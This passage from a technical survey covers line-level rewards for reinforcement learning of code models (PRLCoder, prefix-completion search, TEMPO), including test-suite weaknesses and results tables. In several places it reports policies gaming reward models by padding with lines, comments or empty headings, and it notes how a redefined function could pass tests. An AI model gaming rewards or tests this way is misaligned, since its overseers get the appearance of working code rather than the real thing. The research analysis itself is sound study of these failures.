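A new test can give RLTF a line to penalise by revealing a crash that the other tests missed. For example, a function that averages a list may pass every test until someone adds one with an empty list, which makes the function divide by zero. Finding the crash requires only an input, so a wrong expected output does not affect which line gets the penalty. But the task must allow the input, because an invalid input can make a correct program crash.

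More tests don't correct a misplaced penalty, though. Almost any date makes `month_name` crash on line 3, so testing a hundred more dates would still penalise the same correct line. Adding tests does make the adaptive reward more gradual, because each test is worth 0.43 in a suite of three and 0.065 in a suite of twenty.

Adding tests can only shrink the part of the program that StepCoder's mask excludes from the penalty. If the only test of the median function is the failing input 2, 1, 3, six of the twelve lines do not run, and the mask excludes them all. With all six tests from the earlier table, the mask excludes only line 11, so StepCoder penalises ten correct lines along with the faulty one. APPS+ has only about three tests per problem, so the mask would probably help less with a more thorough test suite.

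If we add a test of `price` with an order of twelve items, the test runs line 3 and passes. Line 3 then shares the penalty for the failed test, because the mask excludes only lines that no test ran. A suspiciousness formula would still give line 3 a score of 0, because no failing test ran it. A mask that used only the failing tests would also exclude line 3 from the penalty, and it would exclude the same six lines of the median function however many passing tests we added.

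## Altering one line of a correct program and running the tests

If someone changes one line of a correct program and the tests then fail, the changed line caused the failure. RLTF and StepCoder start from a wrong program instead, so their choice of which part is faulty is a guess. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from correct programs in a system called PRLCoder, which labels altered lines automatically, trains a process reward model on the labels, and uses that model's scores to train a code-writing model. Here a faulty line is one whose alteration makes tests fail, which is the second of the four meanings in the first section.

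### How PRLCoder labels a line

The raw material is 374 problems from MBPP, the collection of basic Python tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and three tests. PRLCoder goes through each reference solution line by line:

1. A teacher model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrites the line. It either mutates it, so that the line does something different, or refactors it, so that the line looks different but does the same thing.
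2. The new line goes back into the otherwise unchanged program, and the system runs all the tests.
3. The line gets a positive label if every test passes and a negative label otherwise.
4. The system hides all the lines below. The task description and the program up to and including the new line become one training example.

Every prefix of the unaltered reference solution also becomes a positive example, without any test.

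The label depends on the test results, not on what the teacher was trying to do. A refactoring that accidentally breaks the program gets a negative label, and a mutation that has no effect gets a positive one. The procedure produced 4,732 positive and 3,669 negative examples, or about 22 per problem. Of these, 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative were for training, and the rest were for validation and testing.

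The fourth step creates a mismatch because the test result depends on the whole program, but the reward model receives only the part up to the altered line. Suppose a correct version of the perimeter function from the first section has `s = 2 * (w + h)` followed by `return s`. If the teacher changes the first line to `s = w + h`, the tests fail and the line gets a negative label. But a policy might write the same first line and then `return 2 * s`, which is correct. The reward model has learned to penalise a line that was wrong only in combination with the rest of one solution. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by basing labels on completions of a prefix.

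### Wrong lines that passed the original tests

Ye and colleagues noticed that some altered lines passed all three MBPP tests despite being wrong. One of their examples is a function that should recognise prime numbers. With its layout tidied, the reference solution reads:

```python
def prime_num(num):
    if num >= 1:                        # line 1
        for i in range(2, num // 2):    # line 2
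            if num % i == 0:            # line 3
                return False            # line 4
            else:                       # line 5
                return True             # line 6
    return False                        # line 7
```

The original tests use the inputs 13, 7 and −1010, and none of them runs line 4. The teacher could change that line to anything that parses, and the changed line would get a positive label.

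To fix this, Ye and colleagues gave the teacher model each program with its tests and asked for "a new test case to achieve full path coverage". They then ran the new tests to check them. For `prime_num`, the teacher added the input 6 with the expected output `False`, which runs line 4. The table shows the labels that four possible alterations would get before and after this addition:

| Altered line | Label with three tests | Label with the input 6 added | Effect of the change |
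|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3: `if not num % i:` | positive | positive | none |
| Line 4: `return True` | positive | negative | 6 now counts as prime |
| Line 3: `if num % (i + 1) == 0:` | positive | positive | 8 now counts as prime |
| Line 6: `continue` | negative | negative | the loop tries more than one divisor |

The new test corrects the second label but not the third, even though the suite now runs every line. The altered line 3 checks for divisibility by 3 instead of 2, which gives the same result for 6, 7 and 13, so this is a case of coincidental correctness.

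The suite doesn't reach full path coverage either. A path is one complete route through a program's branches. None of the four tests uses a number from 1 to 5, for which the loop has no divisors to try. Many programs with loops have too many paths for any suite to cover, and each new test follows only one.

In the fourth row, the reference solution is itself wrong. It returns after trying only the divisor 2, so it treats every odd number from 7 upwards as prime, including 9. It also fails to recognise 2, 3 and 5 as prime. Replacing line 6 with `continue` is only part of the repair. The function must also return `True` when the loop finds no divisor, try divisors up to and including `num // 2`, and reject 1. But PRLCoder changes one line at a time, so it gives the `continue` line a negative label and automatically gives the faulty original line a positive one.

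Faulty reference solutions are not surprising in MBPP, which Hugging Face, the dataset's host, describes as about 1,000 crowd-sourced problems, a subset of which the dataset's creators checked by hand. In another of Ye and colleagues' examples, a function should replace spaces with underscores and underscores with spaces, but the original solution returned after replacing only the spaces. The new test used the text "Hello World_2024", which contains both characters, and Ye and colleagues show a corrected solution next to it. An added test can therefore improve the labels by exposing a faulty reference, if someone then repairs the reference instead of discarding the test.

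### The one-way effect of adding tests

PRLCoder labels a line positive only if the altered program passes every test. Adding tests can therefore only change labels from positive to negative, as with the pass-or-fail verdicts on whole programs described earlier.

If the expected outputs and the reference solution are correct, each change of a label from correct to faulty under a longer test suite is an improvement. The altered program fails a test that the reference passes, so the altered line caused the failure. The longer suite finds more of the faulty lines and never labels a harmless rewrite as faulty.

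If a new test has the wrong expected output, correct rewrites fail it and get negative labels. Harmless rewrites also get negative labels when the test is right but the reference program is wrong. Suppose someone adds the input 9 to the tests of `prime_num`, with the correct output `False`. The reference fails, and so does every refactoring that preserves its behaviour. These rewrites would get negative labels, while the original lines would keep their automatic positive ones. Accepting only tests that the reference passes prevents this, but it also excludes the tests that would reveal the reference's faults.

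The share of wrong lines a suite misses depends on how often each test catches one. If each test catches a wrong line with probability 0.5, independently of the others, three tests miss 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the wrong lines. Four miss 6.25%, and ten miss about 0.1%.

Real tests are not independent, because when one test misses a fault, the next often misses it for the same reason. The inputs 13 and 7 follow the same path through `prime_num`, so if the test with 13 misses a change to line 4, the test with 7 will miss it too. Another example from Ye and colleagues is a function that should move the first element of a list to the end. One generated program keeps every element that differs from the first and then adds the first once. This gives [2, 1] for the list [1, 2, 1] instead of [2, 1, 1], but the program is marked as passing because none of the three test lists contains a repeated element,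 and adding more lists without repeats would not expose the fault.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of the wrong lines are easy to catch and half are hard. Each test catches an easy one with a probability of 0.9 and a hard one with a probability of 0.1, so the average is still 0.5:

| Wrong lines missed | Three tests | Four tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line equally easy to catch | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0.1% |
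| Half easy, half hard | 36.5% | 32.8% | 17.4% |

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) treats the same problem as one of correlation. It borrows a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent tests that a correlated suite is worth:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tests and ρ is the average correlation between two tests' chances of catching a fault. In the half-easy, half-hard example, ρ is 0.64, so ten tests count as about 1.5 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide because it matches the variance in how many tests catch a fault, not the chance that they all miss it. In this example, 1.5 independent tests would miss 36% of the wrong lines, while the ten actual tests miss 17.4%.

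Tests written by language models show a similar pattern. In the study of generated Java tests described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of tests in a suite was only weakly related to the share of real faults it detected. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) had six models add tests to the existing suites of open-source projects. They counted a test as useful if it ran without errors and increased line coverage or the share of mutants killed. Depending on the model, 8% to 36% of the new tests were useful, and in Python 4% to 20% were. A fourth test for a short MBPP function is easier to write than a new test for a project that already has a suite, so PRLCoder's teacher probably produced a higher share of useful tests.

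It might be better to ask for a test that catches a particular altered line. PRLCoder already has the altered lines this requires, since each one that passes the tests is either harmless or a fault that the suite missed. *RM -RF* describes a system at Meta that writes tests to kill specific mutants, and many of the tests that engineers accepted improved the mutation score without increasing line coverage. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses this idea as a training reward. In one example, a second model makes eight faulty variants of a patch, and a new test is rewarded for the variants it catches. A test that only confirms that the reported input no longer causes an error catches at most one of the eight, so it receives almost no reward.

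### How much the added tests helped

Nobody has measured how much the added tests improved PRLCoder. The February 2025 paper gives examples but doesn't count the labels that changed, and it includes no training run that used only the original three tests. It also doesn't separate the altered lines that passed from the unaltered reference lines, so the number of labels that could have changed is unknown.

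In November 2025, Ye and colleagues published a later version that replaces MBPP with APPS+, the cleaned collection from the StepCoder project, and describes no added tests. They did revise about 20 reference solutions, because those solutions listed cases one by one and so were unsuitable for altering line by line. APPS+ has about three tests per problem, so the later labels may have the same weakness that Ye and colleagues found in MBPP.

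Counting the changed labels would help, but the count alone could be misleading about how many errors remain. The first training set has 2,674 negative examples. Suppose that every problem had four tests. If all wrong lines were equally easy to catch, about 180 more would be hidden among the positive examples, and the fourth test would have corrected about 180 labels. If half were hard to catch, about 1,300 would still be hidden, and the fourth test would have corrected about 150. The number of remaining errors differs by a factor of about seven even though the number of corrections is similar.

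A proper experiment would keep the altered lines fixed and vary only the tests:

- Label the same lines three times, using the original tests, the tests with PRLCoder's additions, and a much larger suite such as the one from EvalPlus. Before that, repair or remove any faulty reference solutions.
- Have people check a sample of the labels that changed and a sample of those that did not.
- Train a separate reward model on each set of labels, and compare all of them on the same hand-checked lines.
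- Train a policy with each reward model, several times each, and measure the results on new problems.

The experiment would also need a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen positive labels to negative. Adding tests increases the number of negative labels, which could make a reward model stricter even if the new labels were no more accurate.

### From labels to rewards

The reward model in the February version is based on UniXcoder, a small model trained on code. On the test examples, it agreed with 84% of the positive labels and 65% of the negative ones, or 76% overall. Always answering "positive" would have scored 56%. The labels in this comparison came from the same unit tests as the training labels, so repeating the tests' labeling mistakes could raise the model's score. It is also unclear whether different versions of the same program appeared in both the training and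 test examples, which would make the task easier.

The model has an accuracy of 65% on faulty lines, so it misses about a third of them. Its mistakes on correct lines may matter more, because most lines in a typical program are correct. If the same rates applied to a ten-line program with one faulty line, the model would on average flag 0.65 faulty lines and 1.4 correct ones.

The rates may be worse for lines that come after a fault. In the training examples, the altered line is always the last one shown, so no example has right lines after a wrong one. The policy often writes such programs, and the training data don't define how to score the lines after the fault.

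In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a score at the end of each line and nothing in between:

reward at token t = R(d, wᵢ) if t ends line i, otherwise 0

Here d is the task description, wᵢ is the program up to the end of line i, and R is the reward model's score. PRLCoder then subtracts a penalty, which keeps one update from changing the policy too much:

penalty = β × log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) )

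The fraction is the token's new probability divided by its probability under the old policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The November version compares against the policy from before reinforcement learning, which also limits how far the policy can drift over all of training.

PPO turns these rewards into advantages. The policy is CodeT5+, with 770 million parameters, and the value model is based on T5. The policy first learns by imitation from the same 374 problems, then generates four programs for each of 400 other problems. As with the step scores in *DeepSeekMath*, a low score on one line also lowers the advantages of earlier lines, but here the effect weakens with distance and disappears if the value model already predicted the low score.

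The reward contains no test results from the policy's own programs. Tests influence this stage only through the labels that trained the reward model, so a policy might learn to write lines that score well but don't work. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *ReCode* with a related reward model, which scored the reasoning a policy wrote before its code. When they simply added this score to the test reward, the score rose to nearly its maximum within 50 training steps, while the policy's performance on coding problems stagnated.

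Fan and colleagues avoided this by counting the reasoning score only when the program passed every test. The same rule would be less useful for line labels because it would discard the scores of all failing programs, where finding the faulty line would help most.

### Results with line rewards

Ye and colleagues compared PRLCoder with several kinds of outcome reward. They generated 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests:

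| Training | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@80 | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 18.0% | 60.3% | 12.5% | 38.0% |
| Outcome reward model trained on altered programs | 20.1% | 57.9% | 13.2% | 40.1% |
| Outcome reward model trained on a teacher's rankings | 18.2% | 62.0% | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| PPOCoder, which rewards compiler and test results | 18.5% | 61.9% | 13.0% | 40.0% |
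| PRLCoder | 18.7% | 63.8% | 13.6% | 41.8% |

On MBPP, an outcome reward beat line rewards by 1.4 points at pass@1. This is the closest comparison in the table, because the outcome reward model and PRLCoder's reward model learned from the same altered programs. But the outcome reward lowered pass@80 below that of the untrained policy. Ye and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward model had a strong bias towards wrong code in its training data and so misjudged some correct programs.

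PRLCoder had the highest pass@80. It gained the most on problems with long reference solutions, where it scored 59.6%, compared with 50.0% for supervised learning alone. The MBPP test set has only 100 problems, so PRLCoder's overall lead of 1.8 points over the best outcome reward amounts to about two problems. The paper gives one score for each method and no measure of how much the scores vary between training runs.

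Some of the gain didn't require reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues also used the line reward model to select from the policy's own programs, then fine-tuned the policy on the selected ones. The fine-tuned policy scored 62.2% at pass@80, which achieved more than half of PRLCoder's improvement over supervised learning.

The percentages in the paper's text are inconsistent. The introduction gives an improvement of 10.5% over the starting model and 5.1% over outcome rewards, but the list of contributions gives 4.4% over outcome rewards. In the tables, PRLCoder's relative gain over the starting model is between 3.4% and 5.8% on MBPP and at most 10.0% on HumanEval.

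Two different test sets are called "MBPP+", and scores on them are not comparable. Ye and colleagues use the name for MBPP with their added tests, while EvalPlus uses it for its own, much larger suite. According to EvalScope's *MBPP-Plus* page, the EvalPlus suite also has corrected reference programs and clearer task descriptions.

The November version used a larger policy, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with 6.7 billion parameters, and a newer teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It also tried altering whole blocks of code instead of single lines. Besides PPO, it used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a reward model. DPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prefix, one that passed the tests and one that failed. It minimises

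DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

where c is the chosen continuation, r is the rejected one, π is the policy's probability for each, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen continuation more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Training | APPS+ problems solved at pass@1 |
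|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 30.0% |
| Outcome reward model trained on altered programs | 30.8% |
| RLTF | 32.4% |
| PPO with line labels | 35.2% |
| StepCoder | 36.1% |
| DPO with line labels | 36.7% |
| DPO with block labels | 38.8% |

With PPO, line labels did much better than the outcome reward model but slightly worse than StepCoder, which uses whole-program rewards with a curriculum and a mask. Ye and colleagues took StepCoder's score from its original paper, so differences in set-up could explain the 0.9-point gap. They suggest that the line reward model, which was about 75% accurate during training, limited PPO's results. They think altering unimportant lines added confusing examples and long prefixes made the later lines hard to score.

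DPO with block labels gave the best result, but the experiment doesn't show that finer labels were the reason. It didn't include a DPO run on pairs of whole programs, so part of the advantage over outcome rewards may come from DPO itself. Block labels also did better than the finer line labels when both were used with DPO. A block may be easier to judge than a single line such as `else:` because it often does one recognisable job.

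### Artificial faults and a model's own mistakes

A reward model trained on altered reference solutions is useful only if it recognises the mistakes a policy makes. Ye and colleagues report that the two kinds of errors overlap significantly, but the February version gives only two examples. In one, the function should check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The teacher changed `==` to `!=` in the comparison of the list's length with the number of distinct values, and the untrained policy made the same mistake when it wrote the function. In the other, the function should find lowercase words joined by an underscore. The teacher changed the pattern to require capital letters before the underscore, while the policy required them after it.

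*MHPP* (2024) found that different models made similar mistakes on the same MBPP and HumanEval problems, so the errors a teacher model introduces may resemble those another model would make. But the models in that study were trying to solve the problems, whereas PRLCoder's teacher starts from a solution and deliberately damages it.

Changing one line also can't reproduce every kind of mistake. A policy may misunderstand the task and write ten lines that fit together but solve the wrong problem. It may also leave out a necessary check, in which case no existing line is faulty. Such omissions are common in real software, where a fifth or more of the official repairs that Shi and colleagues examined only added lines. About four fifths of CodeT5+'s attempts at MBPP failed, and many of those programs probably had more than one fault.

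A direct test would be to have people label the lines of programs that the policy wrote, and then measure the reward model's accuracy on those lines. Altering the policy's own passing programs instead of the reference solutions could reduce the mismatch, because the altered programs would look more like the policy's usual code. However, some of the starting programs would be incorrect despite passing the tests, and all their unaltered lines, including the faulty ones, would get positive labels.

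## Finding the line after which no completion passes

Dai and colleagues avoid PRLCoder's dependence on one particular solution by checking whether any continuation of a prefix works. They cut off one of the policy's programs after a line and have the policy finish it up to 20 times. If at least one of the finished programs passes every unit test, the prefix counts as correct. The faulty line, in the third sense given in the first section, is the first one whose prefix fails this check.

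### The search on a five-line program

This function should return the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty:

```python
def mean(nums):
    total = sum(nums)        # line 1
    count = len(nums)        # line 2
    if count == 0:           # line 3
        return None          # line 4, should be return 0
    return total / count     # line 5
```

It fails a test with an empty list. Checking all five prefixes could take 100 completions, so Dai and colleagues use binary search:

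1. The middle line is line 3, so the policy completes lines 1 to 3. One completion returns 0 for an empty list and passes every test. The search accepts this prefix and moves on to lines 4 and 5.
2. The middle of 4 and 5, rounded down, is 4. Lines 1 to 4 return `None` for an empty list whatever the rest of the function does, so all 20 completions fail.
3. No lines are left to check between 3 and 4. Lines 1 to 3 get the label +1, and lines 4 and 5 get −1.

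Line 5 gets −1 although it is correct, because the label describes the whole prefix. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Focused-DPO* (2025) found that the code after an error was not a significant cause of failure, so many of these −1 labels are probably on harmless lines.

The binary search comes from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). With k completions per prefix and M steps, the number of completions grows with k × log M instead of k × M. Dai and colleagues' programs average about 17 lines. At 20 completions per prefix, searching a program of that length takes at most five prefixes and 100 completions, compared with 340 completions for checking every line.

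Skipping half the lines is valid if the search can determine for certain whether a prefix has a correct completion. Suppose lines 1 to 4 have one. Then line 4 followed by that completion correctly completes lines 1 to 3. By the same reasoning, every shorter prefix also has a correct completion, so the labels can change from +1 to −1 only once.

A policy can fail all twenty attempts after one line and still succeed after a later one. If line 3 contains the idea that solves the problem, the policy may usually succeed after line 3 but almost never after line 2, because it would have to generate line 3 itself. In an illustration by Luo and colleagues, the share of correct completions rises from 25% after step 4 to 50% after step 6, then drops to 0 after step 7.

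*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut each of a set of failed solutions to competition mathematics problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. This is some evidence that a single turning point is realistic, though code may behave differently.

### How 20 samples can give the wrong label

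Luo and colleagues assume that the check makes no mistakes, but sampling can cause two kinds. A good prefix may fail because the policy rarely finishes it correctly, and a bad prefix may pass because the tests miss a fault. Suppose that 5% of the completions of a good prefix succeed, that 2% of the completions of a bad prefix are false passes, and that completions are independent:

| Completions per prefix | Good prefix rejected | Bad prefix accepted |
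|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 33% |
| 60 | 5% | 70% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% |

If a completion passes 5% of the time from a good prefix and 2% of the time from a bad one, testing 20 completions rejects 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of good prefixes and accepts 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of bad ones. Sampling more completions reduces the first error but increases the second. Requiring two passes out of 20 would cut the share of bad prefixes accepted to 6%, but it would reject 74% of the good ones.

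This makes weak tests more harmful than with an outcome reward. If 2% of programs are false passes, an outcome reward is wrong for only those programs, while the label of a bad prefix is wrong a third of the time. The effect is smaller if the false passes are concentrated in a few tasks. If a tenth of the tasks have a false-pass rate of 20% and the rest have none, the search accepts nearly every bad prefix in those tasks, but only about 10% of bad prefixes overall.

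A mistake also affects lines that the search never checks. If all 20 completions of lines 1 to 3 of `mean` fail by chance, the search moves to lines 1 and 2, accepts both, labels the correct line 3 as the first faulty one and never checks line 4.

Dai and colleagues give an example that looks like this kind of mistake. The task is to find the shortest password that doesn't appear inside any password on a list of dangerous ones. The search labels every line from `def generate_strong_password():` onwards as −1, but that line only names a function, so it could hardly make the task impossible. The reward model trained on many such labels gives the same line +0.87, and its scores turn negative two lines later. Training can therefore smooth out some sampling errors, at least if they don't follow a pattern.

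As with PRLCoder, adding tests can only change labels from +1 to −1, so for the same completions the turning point stays the same or moves earlier. A test with a wrong expected output can make the search label every line as faulty.

### Wrong lines that later code can repair

Now suppose line 4 of `mean` is correct but line 1 is `total = sum(nums[1:])`, which leaves out the first number. The policy can still make the function correct by ending it with `return sum(nums) / count`. An ideal search therefore accepts lines 1 to 4 and labels only the last line, `return total / count`, as faulty, although most programmers would blame line 1.

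The sampled label depends on how often the policy repairs the mistake. If it never does, every prefix fails and the search correctly labels line 1 as the first faulty line. If it repairs the mistake in 5% of completions, the search accepts any given prefix 64% of the time. If it usually repairs the mistake, the search will nearly always label line 5 instead, so a better policy can produce less accurate labels for this kind of fault.

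Python also lets a completion define a second function called `mean` below the first, and the tests will then use the new one. This more drastic fix would let even the version that returns `None` pass. The method works only because policies rarely do this.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes the error that decides a failure from the point after which the agent never recovers. It also records when the error first becomes visible. In one run, the agent never recovered after step 7, but the error first became visible at step 14. Prefix completion looks for the point after which the agent never recovers, which may come well after the error itself.

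For compiler errors, the gap between the faulty line and the line after which no completion passes is often small. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a tool that checks unfinished Rust programs for errors that no later code can repair. In 961 faulty files, the tool typically reported an error three lines after the place the ordinary compiler named for the finished file, and in a quarter of cases it reported the error at exactly that place. Part of the delay is unavoidable, since code that uses an undefined name becomes valid if a later line defines it. Later code may have more ways to repair a logic error.

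### Using the scores as rewards and as a value model

Dai and colleagues took programs from four stages of an ordinary reinforcement learning run, so the labels would cover the mistakes a policy makes as it improves. They trained a reward model to predict the label of each prefix.

The first is dense rewards, meaning a reward at the end of every line as well as one for the whole program:

total reward = test result + λ × (1/T) × Σ R(x, y≤ₘ)

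Here x is the task, y≤ₘ is the program up to the end of line m, T is the number of lines, and R is the reward model's score, between −1 and +1. The test result is 1 or 0. The weight λ is 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes. As in PRLCoder, training also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy.

If the model scores the five lines of the original `mean` as +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, the line scores average 0.2 and the total reward is 0.05. A failing program can get at most 0.25 and a passing one gets at least 0.975, so line scores mainly rank failing programs against each other.

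The second use is value initialisation, in which Dai and colleagues start PPO's value model from the reward model's weights because both models have to score unfinished programs. This doesn't change the rewards, and PPO keeps correcting the value model during training, so mistakes in the line labels should do less lasting damage than they can when the labels are used as rewards.

### How the policy exploited the line rewards

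Without the division by T, the policy could increase its reward by writing more lines. Twenty harmless lines scoring 0.9 each would add 20 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 4.5 to a failing program's reward, more than four times the reward for passing the tests. Dai and colleagues saw the policy do this, so they divided each line's score by the number of lines.

The policy could still raise its average score by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code. Five comments with a score of +1 would raise the average for `mean` from 0.2 to 0.6. Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a label of 0 when training the reward model. Five comments scored 0 would lower the average to 0.1. The incentive remains when a program's average is negative, because comments scored 0 bring the average closer to zero.

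Other researchers pay for good steps only when the final result is correct, as Fan and colleagues do with reasoning scores. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, compared this rule with paying for steps in every attempt. Their policy writes tests instead of programs. It must find an input that exposes a bug and predict the correct output, and their reward model scores the steps of its reasoning:

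| Reward | Tests that expose the bug and have the right output |
|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 25.2% |
| Step scores for every attempt | 23.3% |
| Step scores only for fully successful attempts | 27.7% |

When every attempt could earn step scores, the policy learned to write the required headings with almost nothing under them. Dai and colleagues give line scores ten times as much weight in failing programs as in passing ones, which is nearly the opposite of the successful rule. This may have worked for them because the scores could add at most a quarter of the reward for passing. In Gan and colleagues' system, a step score could be worth up to half the reward for a fully successful test.

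### Results on two models

Dai and colleagues trained two models of similar size, the public Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's own Doubao-Lite, on about 30,000 coding problems. They measured the share of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over ten attempts. LiveCodeBench is a collection of 612 newer programming problems:

| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, test rewards only | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% |
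| Qwen, value initialisation | 75.4% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen, dense rewards | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen, both | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Doubao, test rewards only | 65.1% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
| Doubao, value initialisation | 69.8% | 63.3% | 28.2% |
| Doubao, dense rewards | 70.0% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| Doubao, both | 70.9% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

Using both methods raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Doubao, which is about 16 and 10 more problems solved. Neither model improved much on the hardest problems, where every version solved less than 3%. The table gives one result per setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

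The choice of training data for the reward model mattered as much as whether to use one. Dai and colleagues sorted the policy's programs into three kinds: those that passed, those that failed but had a prefix the search accepted, and those with no accepted prefix. They then trained Doubao with reward models built from different selections:

| Data for the reward model | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| All programs | 26.9% |
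| Without tasks where no program had an accepted prefix | 27.8% |
| Only tasks with more than one kind of program | 26.9% |
| Only failing programs with an accepted prefix | 29.8% |

Three of the four selections scored below the 28.2% that Doubao reached with test rewards alone, so poorly chosen line labels can be worse than none. The best selection leaves out programs whose lines all have the same label (apart from comments), because these reveal little about where a fault is. It also leaves out many tasks with broken tests, because a test that rejects every correct program leaves no accepted prefix. However, the reward model is then never trained on a finished program that passes.

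Line scores consistently helped with responses longer than 100 tokens, but made no difference or did slight harm with shorter ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the policy already explores short problems well enough, so the reward model adds little except its own bias. However, the policy determines the length of its responses, so long and short responses may also differ in the kind of problem they solve.

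The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from putting scores on the right lines, because no run gave the same scores to whole programs. Gan and colleagues made this comparison for their test writer by combining the step scores of each attempt into one number. The best method, taking the lowest score, reached 26.8%, compared with 27.7% when each step kept its own score, a difference of about four of the 437 evaluation tasks.

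### Is wrong code unlikely to pass several tests?

Dai and colleagues argue that checking each step matters less in code than in mathematics, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests. They therefore give line scores little weight once a program passes. A wrong program that passes the tests gets a reward between 0.975 and 1.025, so even a reward model that scored the faulty lines correctly could barely lower it.

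The error rates in training collections described earlier cast doubt on this premise. Fan and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model from the same family as one of Dai and colleagues' policies, scored 88.4% with the original HumanEval tests and 84.1% with the longer EvalPlus suite. On MBPP, its score fell from 83.5% to 71.7%, so about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests failed the longer suite. Some of those programs may still be correct, since longer suites also contain mistakes.

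So the premise is reasonable for most single programs if the tests are good. The search relies on a stronger premise, because it labels a bad prefix correctly only if all 20 of its completions fail. The best data selection leaves out programs that passed, which removes the policy's own false passes from the reward model's training but does not remove false passes among the completions.

### Averages instead of a single success

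Labeling each line with the share of completions that pass makes a single false pass less harmful. With 20 completions, one false pass changes the label from 0 to 0.05, instead of from −1 to +1 under the any-success rule. The share also reflects a fall in the success rate from 90% to 10%, which the any-success rule misses almost completely.

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scored each line of MBPP programs this way and trained a model to choose among candidate programs. The model chose correctly 0.92 points more often than one trained only on whole-program results. Scores for later lines helped, but scores for early lines could make the choice worse. The policy has more chances to go wrong when it starts from an early prefix, so its success rate understates how good the prefix is. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO*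 (2026) adds that early prefixes need very many completions, and that with too few, rewards for single tokens can do worse than an outcome reward.

*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels the steps of a plan that the model writes before its code. A step's label is the average test pass rate of all the programs that follow from it. In the paper's example, six programs follow from one step and pass 96%, 86%, 100%, 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, so the step's label is 57%. A later step that leads only to the last three programs gets 21%.

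Li and colleagues found that a reward model trained in the usual way, on the problem and the plan alone, was no better than random at choosing among programs. It became useful when they also gave it the finished code and the errors from running it. This contrasts with Dai and colleagues' results, where the reward model is never given the results of a test run. One likely reason is that a plan reveals less than code about the mistakes the finished program will contain. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) likewise found that feedback on finished programs guided code generation better than line scores did.

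Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *FunPRM* that a model that needs the finished program can't score an unfinished one. Their reward model scores one function at a time, because scoring single lines would take too many steps. They treat the completion-based labels as noisy and adjust them during training, keeping changes that help the model predict the test results of finished programs. When the model chose among eight programs by OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached 80.9% on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 80.2% without the adjustment, a difference of one problem. A line-by-line reward model reached 78.1%, and one that scored whole programs reached 79.4%.

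### Comparing programs that share a beginning

Generating the completions for Dai and colleagues' labels takes a lot of compute, and training discards them once the label is known. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) instead uses the programs that GRPO already generates. Its method, TEMPO, arranges them in a prefix tree, where programs share a branch until the first token at which they differ. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the programs that begin with it.

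Suppose a group has four programs and only program A passes. All four have the same first line. A and B also share a second line, while C and D share a different one:

| Prefix | Programs | Value | Change from the previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | A, B, C, D | 0.25 | |
| Second line of A and B | A, B | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Second line of C and D | C, D | 0 | −0.25 |
| Third line of A | A | 1 | +0.50 |
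| Third line of B | B | 0 | −0.50 |

TEMPO adds these changes to GRPO's advantages at the tokens where programs diverge. With simple addition, B's advantage of −0.25 becomes 0 where its second line diverges from that of C and D, and −0.75 where its third line diverges from A's. B's other tokens keep −0.25. TEMPO therefore penalises B most where it diverges from A, the passing program.

This requires programs to begin with exactly the same tokens. Two programs that differ only in the name of their first variable share almost no prefix, so TEMPO gives them nearly the same advantages as GRPO. The values are also rough, since each third-line value in the example depends on only one program.

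*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) deliberately creates branches while training agents that work in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. When the policy's next step is uncertain, the system saves a snapshot of the sandbox and tries several continuations from it. Each continuation's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four succeeds, its advantage is 1 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.33. Earlier steps on the same path receive a reduced share of this credit.

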